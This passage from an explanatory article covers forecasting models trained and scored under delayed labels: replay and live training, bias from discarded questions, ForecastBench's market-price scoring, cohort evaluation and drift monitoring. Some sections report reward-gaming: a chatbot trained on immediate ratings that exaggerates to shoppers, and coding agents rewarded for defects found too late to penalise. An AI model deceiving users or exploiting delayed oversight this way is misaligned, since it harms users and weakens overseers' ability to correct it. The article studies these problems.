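The trained model also beat a model about seven times its size. But the starting point was weak, since always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

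In these replays, the model worked from material the developers had collected beforehand, and training cannot supply facts missing from that material. In the Thinking Machines article, training helped more when the model had prepared research and special forecasting tools. It raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 with them and by only 3 points without them, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

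*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) included web search in the training. For each of 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, the model could take up to ten steps, including at most three web searches, and filters removed material from after the forecast date. The reward depended only on the final probability, but training also changed how the model searched. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of test questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

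The trained model's forecasts scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, slightly better than the 0.256 scored by Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Always answering 50% would have beaten both. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those the market priced between 10% and 90%, then hid the price from the models. When the models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, while the market itself scored 0.189. The study is good evidence that training can change how a model searches, but weak evidence that it makes forecasts accurate enough to use.

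Replay can't use questions that are still open. Levy trained on 512 open questions by treating Polymarket's current price as the correct answer, which removes the wait and most of the luck in single outcomes. After training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters was closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. But the training rewarded closeness to the market, so this result doesn't show that the small model predicts events better. The method also copies the market's mistakes and needs an actively traded market for every question.

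### Waiting for live events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a language model on its forecasts once the real answers are available. The system collects possible events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. At 20:00 each day, the model searches the web and forecasts events that should resolve the next day, and the system stores four trajectories per question. At 20:30 the next day, the system fetches the answers, adds Brier rewards to the stored trajectories and updates the model.

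The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days on 500 questions a day. They tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while Brier scores and ECE fell. The models also improved on a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions.

An important advantage of a live system over replay is that nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. A live system also trains the model on the search results it would find in use. But eight days of next-day questions are weak evidence about training on outcomes that an institution confirms months later.

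### Discarding questions without an answer

Han and colleagues used next-day questions, but over five days of observation they could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time for 35.65% of them on average. Some sources had not yet published the result, and some events may have been postponed or cancelled. The researchers discarded these questions, which they acknowledge wastes computation and useful training data.

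Discarding questions can also bias the forecasts. Let a₁ be the chance that an answer is retrievable on time if the event happens, and a₀ the chance if it does not. Take many questions whose true probability is p. A share p × a₁ of them produces a "yes" on time, and a share (1 − p) × a₀ produces a "no". Among the questions that earn a reward, the share of "yes" answers is therefore

q = p a₁ / [p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀].

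A proper scoring rule gives the highest average reward to the forecast that matches this share, so the model learns q instead of p.

Suppose p = 0.5, a₁ = 0.8 and a₀ = 0.5. Of 1,000 questions, 500 have the answer "yes" and 500 "no", but the system retrieves 400 of the first group and 250 of the second. The rewarded forecast is then 400/650, or about 0.62, instead of 0.5. The values of a₁ and a₀ are illustrative. Han and colleagues measured neither, so nobody knows whether their models have this bias or in which direction. The example discards 35% of the questions, so losing as large a share as they did is compatible with an error this large.

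The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (a₁ / a₀).

The bias from discarding questions depends only on the ratio of a₁ to a₀. If the ratio is 1, there is no bias, however many questions are lost. At the illustrative ratio of 1.6, the model would learn to forecast 15% when the true probability is 10%, and 94% when it is 90%. It would forecast 62% for an event with an even chance, which worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.013, roughly the lead that Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' ensemble had over o1. Counting the missing answers as "no" would cause the opposite error, because some of those events did happen, and the model would learn to forecast 40% for the same event.

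The ratio probably depends on the kind of question. A weather service publishes the day's highest temperature whatever it is, so a₁ and a₀ should be nearly equal. If a minister resigns, the resignation makes the news within the hour, but a source may publish nothing if the minister stays. Negative outcomes can also be reported sooner, as when a laboratory can rule out a disease with one test but needs a second to confirm it.

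Questions of the form "Will this happen by December?" are an extreme case. In June, they can have resolved only if the event has already happened, so a₀ = 0 and the reward favors a forecast of 100% whatever the true probability. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues guarded against this in their test set by including only questions whose original closing date had passed, but they don't describe the same precaution for their training questions.

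Evaluation may not reveal the bias. FutureWorld's daily benchmark also leaves out unresolved questions, although it waits an extra day for answers. If a test set is missing the same kinds of answers as the training set, a model that predicts 62% when the true probability is 50% will look perfectly calibrated.

### Asking again, or weighting

The simplest remedy is to keep unanswered questions and check them again each day. Suppose that, in the example, every missing answer arrives one day late. The first update uses 400 "yes" and 250 "no" answers. The second uses 400 "yes" and 250 "no" answers from the new batch, plus the 100 "yes" and 250 "no" answers missing from the first, which makes 500 of each. The bias disappears once late answers arrive as fast as new questions go unanswered. It lasts longer if the delays are long or the number of questions is growing, because quick answers then remain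 over-represented. Checking again doesn't help with events that organisers cancel or questions that nobody ever settles.

Another remedy is to weight each answered question by the inverse of its chance of being answered in time. Each "yes" would count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each "no" 1/0.5 = 2 times, so the 400 "yes" answers and the 250 "no" answers would each count as 500. The weight has to depend on the outcome. If a developer knows only that 65% of questions resolve on time and weights each one by 1/0.65, all the answers are scaled equally and the forecast stays at 62%. The developer must also apply the weights after any division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise cancel them.

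To estimate a₁ and a₀, the developer needs a set of older questions whose answers have all arrived, so weighting also requires some repeated checking. As with classifier weights, the delays must stay stable, and very small values of a₁ or a₀ make the update noisy. Weighting can't correct "by December" questions before their deadline, because a₀ = 0 until then.

### Old trajectories and short questions

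Waiting also makes the stored trajectories out of date, because the model has changed slightly by the time the rewards arrive. On FutureWorld's timetable, each day's forecasting begins half an hour before that day's update, so every trajectory is one daily update old when its reward arrives. If the answers took 90 days, the trajectories would be 90 updates old. Training on them might then strengthen or weaken reasoning that the current model would never produce.

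Developers can correct for this by weighting each trajectory by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This requires storing the original probabilities, and long texts make the ratio extreme. If the current model gives each of 500 tokens, or word fragments, a probability 1% lower than before, the ratio is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the trajectory has almost no effect on training. Algorithms such as GRPO therefore compute the ratio for each token and limit the influence of large changes, which keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact. Thinking Machines used a similar correction for a milder mismatch, in which the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same model.

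Another option is to store the question and the news available at the time, then have the current model forecast again once the answer is known. This produces fresh trajectories, but because the forecast is a replay, the developer must have saved everything the model might search for and must make sure the model has not learned the outcome in the meantime.

Delay also changes which questions the model learns from. If a live system asks one next-day question and one 30-day question every day for 40 days, 39 of the next-day questions but only 10 of the 30-day ones will have resolved by the last day. In an eight-day run, no 30-day question would produce a reward, so the model would get plenty of practice with temperatures and prices but none with court rulings. Replay allows longer horizons, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used questions 7 to 90 days ahead. But the event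 must fall between the end of the model's training data and today, so a model whose data ended a year ago can't practise on two-year outcomes.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes rewards that can be given immediately because they don't depend on the outcome, such as one for consistency between a model's reasoning and its actions. A consistency reward can penalize a forecast that contradicts the model's own reasoning, but not one that is consistent and wrong.

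### When the resolver is wrong

*Future-as-Label* treats the resolver's mistakes as noise, because the resolver never sees the forecasts and so can't favour any of them. That removes one danger, but random mistakes still bias the probabilities. If the resolver gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases, the rewarded forecast is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

With e = 5%, a true probability of 50% stays at 50%, but a true 2% becomes 6.8%. The effect is worst for rare events, including rare, serious harms, where most of the recorded "yes" answers would be errors.

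Resolvers can also get the date wrong. Chandak and colleagues note that news articles sometimes report events late. They dated each event by the earlier of the article's publication date and a date proposed by a language model. Because of the cost, they checked further only for test questions. If both dates are too late, report time replaces reference time, and the model may be rewarded for predicting something that had already happened.

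### The event and its confirmation

Many training questions are about an institution's announcement rather than the event itself. Examples in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* include whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics' report for March 2026 will show annual inflation of at least 4.0%, and whether an official statement will confirm a new payment system between India and Russia by a certain date. These questions are clear and easy to settle, but the correct answer is the probability of the announcement. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a measles outbreak that the health agency will eventually confirm, and half of such confirmations come within 30 days (F(30) = 0.5). The chance of confirmation within 30 days is then 20%. A model that predicts 20% should be rewarded, but a user who reads that figure as the risk of an outbreak will underestimate the risk by half.

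The difference is more serious when the AI system's actions affect the outcome, because harm discovered after the developer has paid the reward goes unpenalised. Suppose an action brings a benefit B and has a probability h of causing harm of size H. Its true expected value is B − hH. If the developer computes the reward after d days, and F(d) is the share of harms confirmed by then, the expected reward is

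B − h × F(d) × H.

A coding agent, an AI system that writes software, might make a change that is worth 10 points but has a 15% chance of introducing a defect that subtracts 100. On average, the change is worth 10 − 15 = −5 points. If people find half of such defects within 90 days, a reward calculated on day 90 averages 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 points, so training encourages the agent to make such changes.

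Training would also favour harms that take longer to find. If two actions are equally harmful, but people discover 90% of one kind of harm in time to penalise it and only 10% of the other, the second action earns the higher reward on average. This would happen even if the agent didn't intend to hide anything. A developer could apply the penalty once the harm is found, but only if someone has stored the trajectory, which by then may be too old for a reliable update.

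### Simulated hindsight

A developer who can't wait for the consequences of a model's answers could simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers serve as the reward. People usually give the rating right after a conversation, so it depends on how they expect things to turn out. A chatbot can raise their expectations by exaggerating, and training then rewards the exaggeration.

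In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the shopper could not. Under ordinary feedback, the evaluator rated the conversation immediately. Under hindsight simulation, a language model first simulated the shopper's decision and its result, such as discovering that the new television lacks 8K resolution, and then the evaluator gave the rating. During training, the evaluator was also a language model. To measure the real benefit to the shopper, Liang and colleagues scored the outcome −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 if the purchase was suitable, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

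One model trained with immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the real benefit to shoppers was −0.71. Training with hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the benefit to +0.18. A later test with 200 people used another pair of trained models.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
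| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer looking only at them would have had no reason to prefer the second model. The regret rate reflects whether buyers chose to return the product.

A simulated outcome is still a proxy for the real one. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. This protects the evaluator from persuasion, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit a consistent mistake. For example, if the simulator never shows a certain side effect, training will never penalize advice that causes it.

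The shopping experiment was also an easy case, because the answer was already in the product table. There is no such table for whether a medicine will cause harm in five years or how a court will rule. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a smaller, less accurate model, the average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the result for immediate feedback. This suggests that the method can tolerate moderate simulator errors, but the experiment didn't test a simulator that lacks the relevant facts.

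The length of the simulation also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the simulated period grows, if later consequences count for less by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99 a day and a 90-day simulation, the consequences left out could still make up 0.99⁹¹, or 40%, of the largest possible difference between two actions. The developer still has to compare the simulation with confirmed outcomes when they arrive to find out whether it misses harms within the simulated period or ends before they occur.

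## Scoring forecasts before all the questions have resolved

Delayed answers also make forecasting models harder to test. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and an evaluator asks it about events up to the end of the year. If the evaluator waits for every answer, the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the score is ready. Testing the model on past events gives a score the same day, but information about how those events ended may leak into the test. The evaluator can also score the January forecasts early by using a stand-in for the missing answers, such as current prediction market prices.

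Developers need fast scores to improve their systems. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, treats live tournaments as its main test but describes them as the slowest feedback loop in AI. It developed its agents mostly on questions that had already resolved.

### Testing on past events

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that in this kind of test, known as backtesting, the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose that somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026 but died in 2022, so by 2025 the question had resolved and seemed suitable for a test. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025, and that the question already has an answer, can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health.

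This problem affects real datasets, including one by Halawi and colleagues of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, and it could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way. In another set, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.20 worked out the answers to 10% of the questions, its score would improve to 0.18, a difference large enough to decide many comparisons between models.

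Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which the evaluator could check every possible answer at the time of the test. In 2025, this rule excludes the question about the Queen, because nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes". It excludes every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if the event has already happened. As in training by replay, the event must also happen after the model's training data end, which leaves only a short window. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the rule reduces an already small supply of questions.

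Generating questions from old news doesn't solve the shortage, because journalists mostly report things that happened, and a question's wording can hint at its answer. One generated question was whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers that looked for such hints were right more than 80% of the time on the dataset that included this question.

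Search tools leak later information too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won that October. Filters can remove some pages like this, but they are less useful when the page is old and only its ranking reflects later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. An evaluator could use a simpler or older search method that doesn't draw on later events, but it would probably find worse material.

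Training cutoffs, the dates when a model's training data supposedly ends, are also approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it did not know of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October. The safest start date for test questions is the model's release date, since its developer can't have trained it on anything later.

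Because of these problems, the Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat backtests as conclusive evidence that AI systems forecast as well as the best human forecasters.

### How ForecastBench scores pending questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoided most of this leakage by asking only about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the benchmark and issues new questions every two weeks. It compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have been consistently accurate in forecasting tournaments. Each round now has 500 questions, half of each type.

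Software generates the dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and records of political violence. Each question requires forecasts for up to eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. One example from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its recent 30-day average. Such a question can be answered on the same date whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The answer can still change afterwards, because Karger and colleagues use the latest available data and late reports of riots keep arriving. Early answers will be biased towards "no", because the recent count is incomplete while the older average is nearly complete.

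ForecastBench's market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and ask for a single forecast of the final outcome. Some, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, stay open for years. Under the rule published in 2024, ForecastBench scored a forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. Once the question resolved, the real outcome replaced the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues argued that scoring against the crowd forecast gives a good estimate because crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

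FRI has since changed the ranking. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a "difficulty-adjusted" Brier score, which allows comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions. On the tournament leaderboard, which is open to systems with search and other tools, the adjusted score for a market question is

(f − y)² − (m − y)²,

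where f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day the forecast was due and y is the outcome. A negative result means that the forecaster did better than the market. FRI begins resolving forecasts after 14 days and admits a system to this leaderboard after 50, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

Pending market questions apparently no longer count on that leaderboard. Dominus (2026) analyzed the benchmark's code and data in *The Copier Line* and reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 market questions that had resolved, out of the 90 they had answered.

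### What a market price can't reward

A weakness of the original rule is that it rewards copying the market price. While a question is pending, the score is (f − m)², where m now stands for the latest market price, so a forecast gets the best possible score, zero, only when it equals that price.

Suppose the market puts an event at 50%, but its true probability is 70%. Until the price moves, a forecaster who correctly says 70% scores 0.04, while one who copies the market scores 0. When outcomes arrive, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

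p(1 − p) + (f − p)²,

which is 0.21 for the better forecaster and 0.25 for the copier. The penalty before resolution and the advantage afterwards are both (p − m)². A forecaster who is better than the market therefore looks worse until the outcomes arrive, or until the market comes round to the same view.

Even then, it takes many questions to show that one forecaster is better. In this example, the better forecaster scores 0.16 better than the copier when the event happens and 0.24 worse when it doesn't. It takes about 84 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. If the true probability is 60% and the better forecaster forecasts 60%, it takes nearly 400.

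Models in the tournament can copy market prices, because the question files include a price from ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 was the top model on market questions in October 2025. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it had been shown, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Some models would have scored better by copying the price exactly. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the best language model with access to the price had a Brier score of 0.109, while the price alone scored 0.096, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025). That report's own forecasting system scored 0.075 with the price, so a model can improve on the price.

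Metaculus deals with copying by having the bots in its tournament answer before the site reveals the crowd's forecast, as *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* explains.

### The August 2026 analysis

Dominus tested how much ForecastBench entries add to the market, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries with at least 50 such questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market after a correction for the number of tests. None was significantly better, though the median superforecaster and a system from the company Cassi AI would have been without the correction.

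The adjusted score compares entries with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the question file. Dominus's description of the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown is therefore not quite accurate. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entry that copied the older price would tend to lose. Dominus also calculated the score for copying the price shown, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than that. Most entries therefore add nothing to the price they were given, although this comparison is less strict than the one behind the headline figure.

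FRI told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference for the tournament because its entrants can use tools. Entrants can look up the current price before submitting. Dominus mainly criticizes how people quote the scores, and the article notes that FRI had already disclosed each effect it describes.

A paired test within the benchmark shows what the price is worth. FRI runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without it. The results use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

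(1 − √Brier score) × 100,

so that always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The median was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Simply submitting the price would have scored 70.9.

Forecasters also have little room to improve on the market price for many of the questions, because about half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and *TimeSeek* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models in a different benchmark. A leaderboard with more uncertain questions would give good forecasters more opportunity to show their skill.

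### Models and superforecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions in these tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters still led GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was also the first named system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

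The "indistinguishable" result partly reflects how little data there is. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the 57 market questions that have since resolved determine half of their overall score. The new systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment. FRI warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

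In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that a single round from 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, understates their ability. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but FRI accepts the point about the age of the data. The article also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

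Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question on the site's head-to-head scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they were ahead by 0.26 points in summer 2026, which was far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that it is still unclear how far this extends to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy.

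### Why early leaderboards favour "yes"

Leaving out pending questions removes the reward for copying the market, but it biases leaderboards in the same way that it biases training rewards. This happens because a question about whether something will happen "by December" can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the deadline.

Suppose that on 1 January an evaluator asks 100 such questions about unrelated events, all with a deadline of 31 December. Each event has a 40% chance of happening, and the events that do happen are spread evenly over the year. By the end of March, 10 questions have resolved, all "yes". By the end of the year, 40 have resolved "yes" and 60 "no". The table gives the average Brier score for each of three forecasters, each of whom assigns one probability to all 100 questions.

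| Forecast | March, resolved questions only | March, with prices for pending questions | After December, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The March leaderboard for resolved questions ranks the forecasters in exactly the wrong order. The forecaster who always says 100% has a perfect score, and the one who gives the correct probability comes last. Adding more questions or waiting until the summer would not correct the ranking.

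A difficulty adjustment doesn't help either. It subtracts the market's error on a question from every forecaster's score, and *Beyond Brier* points out that subtracting the same number from everyone can't change their order. If the market price in January was 40%, a forecaster who said 80% appears in March to have beaten the market by 0.32.

Scoring pending questions against market prices restores the correct ranking of forecasters. By the end of March, an accurate market would have lowered the price of each pending question to 33%, because 30 of the remaining 90 events will happen. The 10 resolved questions and the 90 prices then average 40%, the true probability. The gaps between forecasters' scores are also the same as they will be after December, with 0.16 between the first two. This is a good argument for ForecastBench's original rule, but only if the prices are accurate. Using prices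 also means tolerating forecasters who copy the market, though dropping pending questions instead leaves the problem of questions that resolve early.

The direction of the bias depends on the wording. "Will the minister still be in office on 31 December?" can only resolve "no" early, so a mixture of questions may partly cancel out the bias. However, many market questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and these can resolve "yes" early. One in ForecastBench's September 2025 round asked whether the CDC would report at least 10,000 H5 bird flu cases before 1 January 2026. The bias can affect a new system more because it has only recent questions. For a system that has been on a leaderboard for years, older questions whose deadlines have passed will dilute the bias.

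Early results can mislead even without this bias. ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard scores systems only on dataset questions, typically about ten days after their first submission. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. By mid-April, three had fallen below them as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, so the early result was premature by only a few months.

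### Scoring whole cohorts

The solution is to score questions in cohorts. The evaluator fixes a list of questions and a scoring date before anyone makes a forecast. Every question's deadline must fall early enough before the scoring date for slow sources to publish. On that date the evaluator scores the whole list, including questions that resolved months earlier, and publishes no partial rankings before then. In the example, the first leaderboard would appear in January of the following year, using all 100 answers.

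This applies the rule of Paleka and colleagues in advance, because the evaluator can confirm either answer to every question by the scoring date. An evaluator who wants results sooner can ask a separate cohort of questions with a deadline of 31 March, for which "no" is as easy to confirm as "yes". Good performance over three months might not carry over to a year, so the short cohort can't replace the long one.

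Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) show in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that AI agents can do most of the work of writing and resolving a large cohort of questions. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, their system turned news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked the drafts for ambiguity and difficulty, and for whether an agent could later find the answer. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, on subjects that included regulation, court cases and hurricanes. The target deadlines fell between 15 October and 31 December, and the system resolved all the questions together between 15 and 22 January 2026.

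Only 29% of them resolved "yes". A leaderboard in November would probably have shown a higher share, for the reason in the example.

The researchers also found a way to score models that did not exist when the questions were new. In October, agents searched the web for evidence on each question and saved what they found. A model released later could then forecast from that evidence as if it were still October. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out near the end of the year, was tested this way and had the best Brier score, 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. Using saved evidence avoids the leaks of date-limited search, but the newer model's training data can still leak outcomes.

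To resolve the questions, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched for each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties. An expert then checked a random 100 questions by hand and found four errors. In two, the system gave the wrong yes-or-no answer, and in the other two it answered a question it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that the error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

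Errors at this rate have a small effect on the ranking. If the resolver reverses a share e of the answers at random, a forecaster's average Brier score rises by

e × (1 − 2a),

where a is the average distance between the forecasts and the true outcomes. With two reversals per 100 questions, a forecaster with a = 0.25 loses 0.010 and a better one with a = 0.20 loses 0.012. The gap between them shrinks by 0.002, compared with the 0.015 between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Errors would matter more if they were not random. Gemini 3 Pro was both a forecaster and the main resolver, so it could have gained from repeating its own misreadings, and two wrong answers are too few to show whether it did.

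The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, all because the data named in the question were unavailable, in one case because of the 2025 US government shutdown. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. A cohort therefore needs a rule for unpublished figures before forecasting begins, or the resolver may make one up.

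A cohort can also contain fewer independent tests than its size suggests. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire or breakdown in talks could settle many of them. Paleka and colleagues warn that this rewards gambling. A forecaster who guesses how one uncertain event will turn out, and answers every related question to match, will do very badly if the guess is wrong but has a better chance of finishing first than one who states honest probabilities. The scoring rule is proper when forecasters are judged on their average score, but not when only first place wins, so an evaluator should limit the number of questions that depend on one event and compare forecasters over several cohorts.

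## Estimating performance from proxies and audits

A deployed system keeps making decisions while its labels are pending. Its operator can't wait for a scoring date, as an evaluator ranking a cohort of forecasts can, and has to judge from other evidence whether the system still works. One kind of evidence is a proxy, a quantity that is available early and tends to move with the outcome, such as the system's own confidence. Another is an audit, in which someone establishes the true outcome for a sample of cases.

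### What late labels do to monitoring

Operators usually monitor a system by comparing its predictions with labels as the labels arrive. If labels take 60 days, today's accuracy score measures performance on inputs from 60 days ago. It can also measure an older model because, as Awad and Sengar explain, the standard procedure scores the prediction made when the case arrived, even if the developer has since updated the model.

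Prati and de Faria report that a 2026 study by Parreira and Prati tested eleven datasets at seven levels of delay and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. Such a fall can reflect worse predictions as well as worse monitoring, because a model that learns continuously adapts later when its labels arrive later.

Delay does the most harm when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, which researchers call concept drift. For example, fraudsters might start making the kinds of purchases that used to be safe. Awad and Sengar measure the delay relative to the duration of the drift. If a change takes 10,000 cases to complete, the operator still gets some warning from labels that arrive 2,500 cases late. If the change is sudden, the operator makes 2,500 decisions under the new conditions before the first relevant label arrives.

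Drift detectors raise an alarm when a stream of data changes, and most of them monitor the model's error rate. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes that researchers tested two common detectors, ADWIN and EDDM, on the assumption that labels arrive almost immediately. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales et al., 2026) dropped that assumption. It used generated streams of 100,000 cases with four sudden drifts, one every 20,000 cases, and delayed the labels by 10,000 cases. On two of the seven streams, ADWIN typically raised exactly four alarms, an average of 10,032 cases after the drifts. It needed only about 32 cases' worth of new labels to detect each drift, but by then the model had been out of date for half the time between drifts.

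Some other detectors seemed faster only because they raised so many false alarms. One based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test raised more than 1,500 alarms on every stream, so an alarm was always close to a real drift.

Drift is even harder to detect when some labels are missing. In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) studied systems that request labels for only some cases. On one synthetic dataset of 4,000 cases, the drift detector ADWIN performed well only when the system requested labels for more than 25% of cases and the labels arrived less than 200 steps late. Otherwise, ADWIN missed the drift or detected it after the model had recovered.

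Castellani and colleagues therefore switched to a detector that watches the inputs and needs no labels. Banks do something similar with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current distribution of inputs or scores with an earlier one:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If half of a lender's applicants used to score above a certain level and 72% do now, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.21. Solozobov reports that firms typically treat values above 0.2 as significant, but that this threshold has no theoretical basis. A shift in the inputs may be harmless, in which case the alarm wastes the operator's time.

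Monitoring the inputs can't reveal a drift that leaves them unchanged. If customers make the same kinds of purchases as before, but more of those purchases are fraudulent, only outcomes can reveal the change. Castellani and colleagues created drift in most of their datasets by corrupting the most informative inputs, so their tests favoured a detector that monitors inputs.

Some scores can fall even when a classifier has not become worse. Prati and de Faria simulated a classifier that always recognised 85% of positive cases (its recall) and 85% of negative ones (its specificity). When the share of positives fell from 50% to 5%, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, fell from 0.848 to 0.355. An operator can avoid this false alarm by monitoring recall and specificity separately.

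When positive cases are rare, an evaluation window may contain none to score. If a share p of cases is positive, the chance that a window of W independent cases contains no positives is (1 − p)^W. For card fraud at 0.17% of transactions and a window of 1,000, that chance is about 18%. Prati and de Faria found no fraud in 38% of such windows in a real dataset, which is higher than the formula predicts because fraud comes in bursts. Label delay raises the chance further by shrinking the usable window. If the labels for the latest 400 transactions are missing, the chance is 35% even when cases are independent.

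### Confidence-based performance estimation

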